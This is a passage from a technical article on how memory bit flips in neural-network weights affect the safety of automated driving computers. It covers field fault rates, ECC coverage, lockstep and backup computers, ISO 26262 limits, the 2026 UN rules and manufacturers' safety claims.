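Graphics processors have similar error rates. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) analyses 855 days of error logs from Delta, a research computer at the University of Illinois. The logs record 32 double-bit memory errors on its 848 older GPUs. Assuming 40 gigabytes of memory per GPU, that is nearly 6 FIT per gigabit (own arithmetic). Most of these errors occurred while the operators were still testing the machine, and they affected only six GPUs, so the rate in normal operation was lower. *RangeGuard* cites a training run at Meta on 16,384 newer GPUs that uncorrectable memory errors interrupted 72 times in 54 days. With 80 gigabytes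 per GPU, that is about 5 FIT per gigabit (own arithmetic).

These studies variously count faults, reported errors and interrupted jobs, but their results all lie between about 2 and 6 FIT per gigabit. LBC's limit of 250 is at least 40 times higher. None of these memories would meet the large model's limit of 1 without error detection.

Some other published rates are far higher because they count errors instead of faults. *RangeGuard* reports 0.07 errors per chip per month in ByteDance's servers, which is about 96,000 FIT, or a thousand times the fault rate that Beigi and colleagues found (own arithmetic). One defective cell can produce an error each time the computer reads it, so an error count is a poor measure of the number of separate faults.

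Three features of the field data matter for a car:

- **Most memory faults are not soft errors.** Only 39 percent of the faults in one manufacturer's chips and 28 percent in the other's were probably transient. The others came and went or were permanent, so reloading the weights would often not be enough.
- **Multi-bit faults usually spread beyond one word.** Faults confined to a single word made up only 1.03 and 0.02 FIT per chip. The double flip in one weight that Schmedding and colleagues injected is therefore rare in these data. A faulty row or column can corrupt many weights at once, and the share that causes a crash may be much higher than 5.9 percent.
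- **A large fault can reach a small network.** If the memory system spreads the weights over 16 chips, the failure of any one of them damages the network. Whole-chip failures occurred at 0.4 and 0.7 FIT per chip, or 6 to 12 FIT for all 16 (own arithmetic). Such a failure would also damage program code and probably stop the computer, so it would rarely be silent.

Temperature and vibration vary much more in a car than in a data centre, so the rates on the road could differ. For automotive memory, *Error Detecting and Correcting Codes for DRAM Functional Safety* (Buch, 2023) estimates that single-bit errors account for about 70 percent of the failure rate of an LPDDR5X chip, a low-power type of memory. The other 30 percent are multi-bit errors and addressing errors, in which the chip accesses the wrong location. Buch works for Micron, a memory manufacturer. For comparison, he gives an even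 split between single-bit and multi-bit faults in DDR4, but that figure comes from the original study by Beigi and colleagues and predates their correction.

### What ECC contributes

Ordinary ECC detects every double-bit error in a word, so the software can reload the weights or stop the car, but Buch shows that it is much weaker against larger errors. A code with *d* data bits and *e* check bits has 2^(d+e) possible bit patterns, of which 2^d are valid. Each valid pattern has *d + e* neighbours that differ from it in one bit, and the hardware takes these for single-bit errors and "corrects" them. An arbitrary large error goes unnoticed if it produces a valid pattern or one of these neighbours, so the detected share is

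1 − (d + e + 1) × 2^−e

The common code with 64 data bits and 8 check bits would handle 1 − 73/256, or about 71 percent, of errors other than single-bit errors. Buch puts single-bit errors at 70 percent of the total and other errors at 30 percent, so the code would handle 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.71, or about 91 percent of all memory faults (own arithmetic). This is well short of 99 percent, and Buch concludes that memory with such a code doesn't meet the requirements of functional safety. He adds that researchers from two German institutes and Mercedes-Benz reached the same result with a different method.

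One of Buch's remedies is a longer code with 256 data bits and 16 check bits. It detects 99.6 percent of arbitrary large errors and needs half as many check bits per data bit as the shorter code.

The table combines these detection rates with the higher of the two DDR4 fault rates, again assuming 8 gigabits per chip. It shows the dangerous failures in FIT that remain for the weights alone (own arithmetic):

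| Protection | LBC, 5.9% of faults cause a crash | 10 billion weights, 5.9% | 10 billion weights, every fault causes a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ECC | 0.5 | 114 | 1,900 |
| Ordinary ECC, software ignores its reports | 0.1 | 27 | 460 |
| Ordinary ECC, software reacts safely | 0.03 | 7.7 | 130 |
| Longer code, software reacts safely | below 0.001 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

The first-row values in the 5.9 percent columns are probably too high, since most faults flip one bit, and a single flip is half as likely as a double flip to hit the top exponent bit. For the large model, reacting safely to the reports cuts the rate by a factor of 3.5 without using more memory, but 7.7 FIT would still use up most of the budget. Of the options in the table, only the longer code meets the limit in the worst case, where every remaining fault causes a crash.

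Servers often use a stronger method called Chipkill, which spreads each word over many chips so the code can repair the failure of an entire chip. Beigi and colleagues put its rate of uncorrectable faults at zero. But it needs many chips. Their DDR4 calculation assumes 18 per module, while a car computer typically has a few wide ones.

The software can reload weights from the copy in storage, so the memory only has to report errors in them reliably. Buch calculates that the same 8 check bits detect 99.6 percent of arbitrary errors when used only for detection. The software would then have to reload weights after single-bit errors too, but at the DDR4 rates a new fault would appear in the large model only about once in 59 years of continuous operation (own arithmetic). Data that change during the drive have no such copy, so they would still need correction. *RangeGuard* describes a memory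 controller that can apply different codes to different regions of memory, which would allow detection alone for weights and correction for changing data.

*RangeGuard* goes further and protects only the approximate size of each value. The controller divides the possible values into ranges and stores check bits for the range numbers. If a flip moves a weight into another range, the controller restores the correct range and inserts a typical value from it. With 16 check bits per 256 data bits, it can repair up to 64 wrong bits, as long as they harmfully change no more than two values. The repaired weight is slightly wrong, but it can't become enormous. Like SANAI, the method has not yet been tested on driving.

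### Lockstep processors and independent monitors

Calculation errors need a different protection. Safety-critical controllers usually rely on lockstep, in which two processor cores run the same instructions and a circuit checks that their results agree. A wrong addition in one core produces a mismatch within a few clock cycles. Lockstep can't detect a wrong weight that both cores read from shared memory, so ECC is still needed. Lockstep is also more practical for the small programs that check the path and operate the brakes than for the neural network, because duplicating a large graphics processor would roughly double the chip area and power for that part of the computer.

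A monitor on a separate chip covers failures that the main computer can't report. It can check that outputs arrive on time, collect error reports and switch to a backup. To recognise when a damaged network has planned a smooth but wrong path, the monitor also needs its own information about the road, for example from radar or a second network with its own weights.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the radar, lidar and camera channels their own neural networks. Each channel tracks objects separately, and a voter accepts what at least two of them agree on. If a corrupted weight caused an error in the camera channel, the other two would then outvote it. The framework also requires engineers to calculate how often hardware failures would cause the whole arrangement to fail.

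How much voting among three channels helps depends heavily on how independent they are. Suppose each channel fails dangerously at 1,000 FIT, a hundred times the ASIL D limit. Two of the three would then fail in the same hour at a rate of only 0.003 FIT. But if 1 percent of the failures disable all the channels together, for instance through a shared power supply, these add 10 FIT, which is the entire ASIL D limit (own calculation with example values). Voting therefore helps little if the channels keep their weights in the same memory chips. A car that drives only with cameras has no radar or lidar channel to include in the vote, though it could run a second, differently trained network on separate hardware.

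### A second computer that can stop the car

Detecting a fault is only useful if something can still control the car afterwards. On the GPUs in Delta, the hardware may respond to an uncorrectable memory error by ending the program that uses the faulty address. Cui and colleagues found that the GPU remained usable after about 71 percent of double-bit errors. A data centre operator can restart the lost job, but in a moving car, ending the program would interrupt the steering.

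Other parts of the GPU failed much more often than its memory. Cui and colleagues report an average of 800 hours between hardware or connection errors on a node, a computer with about four GPUs, compared with 26,093 hours for memory errors. They left out a large burst of repeated errors from a few defective GPUs. The weakest part was a small control processor, and over 99 percent of its errors put the GPU in an error state. A computer with one GPU would not have errors in the links between GPUs. Excluding those, each GPU averaged one hardware error in about 7,600 hours (own arithmetic). If a car depended on one such GPU and every error were dangerous, the rate of dangerous failures would be about 130,000 FIT. However, these are data-centre products, and an automotive computer may be far more reliable.

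A backup computer can reduce this rate by several orders of magnitude if it works when needed. For example, if the main computer fails once in 7,600 hours and the backup has a failure rate of 1,000 FIT, a car that tests the backup before every one-hour drive loses both at a rate of about 0.07 FIT. If a workshop tests the backup once a year instead, after 365 hours of driving, the rate is 24 FIT, because a broken backup can go unnoticed for months (own calculation with example values). This is why ISO 26262 has a separate target for latent faults. The same reasoning applies to ECC, which a car can test at start-up by writing a deliberately wrong word to memory and checking that the hardware reports it.

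A backup that only has to stop the car needs to work for a few seconds. From 35 mph, moderate braking at 3 metres per second squared takes about 5 seconds and 41 metres (own arithmetic). On a motorway, stopping in the lane is a poor solution, but reaching the hard shoulder requires lane detection, a check for other traffic and perhaps a minute of driving. The more the backup has to do, the more it resembles the main agent, which means it too has a neural network whose weights need protection. The backup also needs its own power supply, at least one working camera and access to the brakes and steering.

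### Who takes over at Level 2 and Level 4

At Level 2 the driver is the backup, which affects the ASIL that engineers assign under ISO 26262. The ASIL depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the car is in a situation where it could occur, and how easily the people involved could avoid it. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) applies this method to camera perception. It uses C2, the second-worst controllability class, where a driver may be able to regain control, and C3, the worst, for a Level 4 car, which has no driver to fall back on. At the highest severity and exposure, C3 leads to ASIL D, which limits random hardware failures to 10 FIT, and C2 leads to ASIL C, which allows 100 FIT.

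openpilot shows how much depends on this assumption. Supercombo's weights fill 0.19 gigabits. With a driver who always reacts in time, 0.1 percent of random faults caused a crash, and a budget of 10 FIT would allow about 54,000 FIT per gigabit. If nobody were at the wheel and every handover ended in a crash, the share would be 21.5 percent and the limit about 250 FIT per gigabit (own arithmetic). Both limits are far above the field rates for memory. For a network this small, random weight faults are a minor problem even without a driver, and failures of the computer as a whole matter more.

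Rubaiyat and colleagues found that openpilot's controller failed to detect a non-negligible share of the hazards that faulty sensor data caused, so it could not warn the driver about them. Steering faults can become dangerous within one to three seconds, so a Level 2 car also needs automatic detection. Its backup can be simpler, though, such as an alarm and gentle braking while the driver takes the wheel.

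A Level 4 car has to respond to a fault without relying on a driver. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) describes how an older edition of the standard handles software errors. At ASIL C, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, which means continuing with reduced functions. At ASIL D, it adds independent parallel redundancy. For a driving agent, that means a second path from the sensors to the brakes that doesn't use the same weights, processor or power supply as the first.

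### What the rules require

ISO 26262 covers memory and processors, but Pavlitska and colleagues point out that it doesn't explicitly mention neural networks. The most detailed guidance on them is in ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles that ISO published in December 2024. It recommends measures such as redundancy and robustness testing. Designers need both documents because a flipped bit is an ordinary hardware fault whose effect depends on the network. *On the Application of ISO 26262* warns that automated vehicles need hardware several orders of magnitude more powerful than traditional controllers, which makes many of the standard's detailed analysis methods very laborious or impossible.

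On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving systems. According to the Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the forum added identical rules to two international agreements. Countries in the 1958 agreement accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China take part only through the 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. A UN official expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027, although WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of only about one month.

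The rules require manufacturers to show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent human. Manufacturers also need an audited safety management system, test tools that meet strict credibility criteria, and continuous monitoring of cars on the road. These duties are general, and the published summaries include no memory failure rate or crash rate under faults. The credibility criteria also apply to virtual tests, so a manufacturer who uses simulated fault injection as evidence would have to show that the simulation is realistic enough.

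Cars must also record safety-relevant data, which could include the log of memory errors that crash investigators would need to identify a corrupted weight.

The rules don't apply to driver-assistance systems, including Level 2 products such as openpilot. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) describes China's plan for mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements for Level 3, where the system drives but a person must take over on request, and for Level 4.

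### What manufacturers claim

Several companies already sell or have announced parts of this protection. The Finnish electronics magazine ETN reports that SK hynix has an LPDDR5X memory chip for cars with an ASIL D certificate from TÜV SÜD, an independent testing company. The certificate covers the process from design to production. SK hynix says the chip behaves predictably even when a fault occurs. ETN adds that ECC alone is no longer enough at this level, which agrees with Buch's calculation. But a certified memory chip doesn't make the computer around it ASIL D, because the software still has to react correctly to the chip's error reports.

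On 2 November 2026, Infineon (2026) announced an agreement with Qualcomm to add a microcontroller-based subsystem to Qualcomm's Snapdragon Ride computers, which run automated driving and the cockpit displays on one platform. According to Libnanews' *Qualcomm–Infineon*, the microcontroller monitors the state of the main chip and coordinates the safety mechanisms. This is a reference design, and the announcement includes no car model, customer or launch date.

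Infineon is also developing a new safety microcontroller, the AURIX RC1, designed to support ASIL D. ETN's *Tulevaisuuden autoa ohjaa RISC-V* says the first samples are expected in the first half of 2027 and that the chip will have up to 12 processor cores and 40 megabytes of internal memory. That memory could hold Supercombo's 23 megabytes of weights, or LBC's weights if a developer stored them as 8-bit integers (own arithmetic). Enough memory would not guarantee that the chip could run either network fast enough to drive.

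NVIDIA claims in its safety report that its driving platform has diverse and redundant computing hardware, sensors and software. The company also runs an inspection laboratory, which a US accreditation body has approved for assessments under standards including ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. A newer NVIDIA framework, Halos SAFE, combines evidence from simulation, hardware tests, road tests and monitoring for Level 2 to Level 4 systems. Motor1's *Comment prouver qu'une voiture autonome est sûre ?* notes that the framework is not a certification and doesn't guarantee that a car is safe.

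NVIDIA argues that no test fleet could prove a rate of one critical event in tens of millions of hours by driving alone. A fleet would have to drive about 300 million hours without a dangerous failure to show with 95 percent confidence that a system stays below 10 FIT. The 8,000 robotaxis that the International Energy Agency counted in China and the United States in 2025 would need roughly ten years to do this if each drove ten hours a day (own arithmetic). Manufacturers therefore have to calculate the failure rate from its component rates. For the weights, that means multiplying a memory fault rate by a crash rate under injected faults.

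None of these company statements includes a crash rate under weight faults. SK hynix's certificate covers how often its memory fails and whether the chip reports the error. Infineon and Qualcomm describe what will monitor the main computer, and NVIDIA describes how it collects evidence. Manufacturers may have measured crash rates for their confidential safety files, but buyers and outside researchers can't check the calculation without that data.
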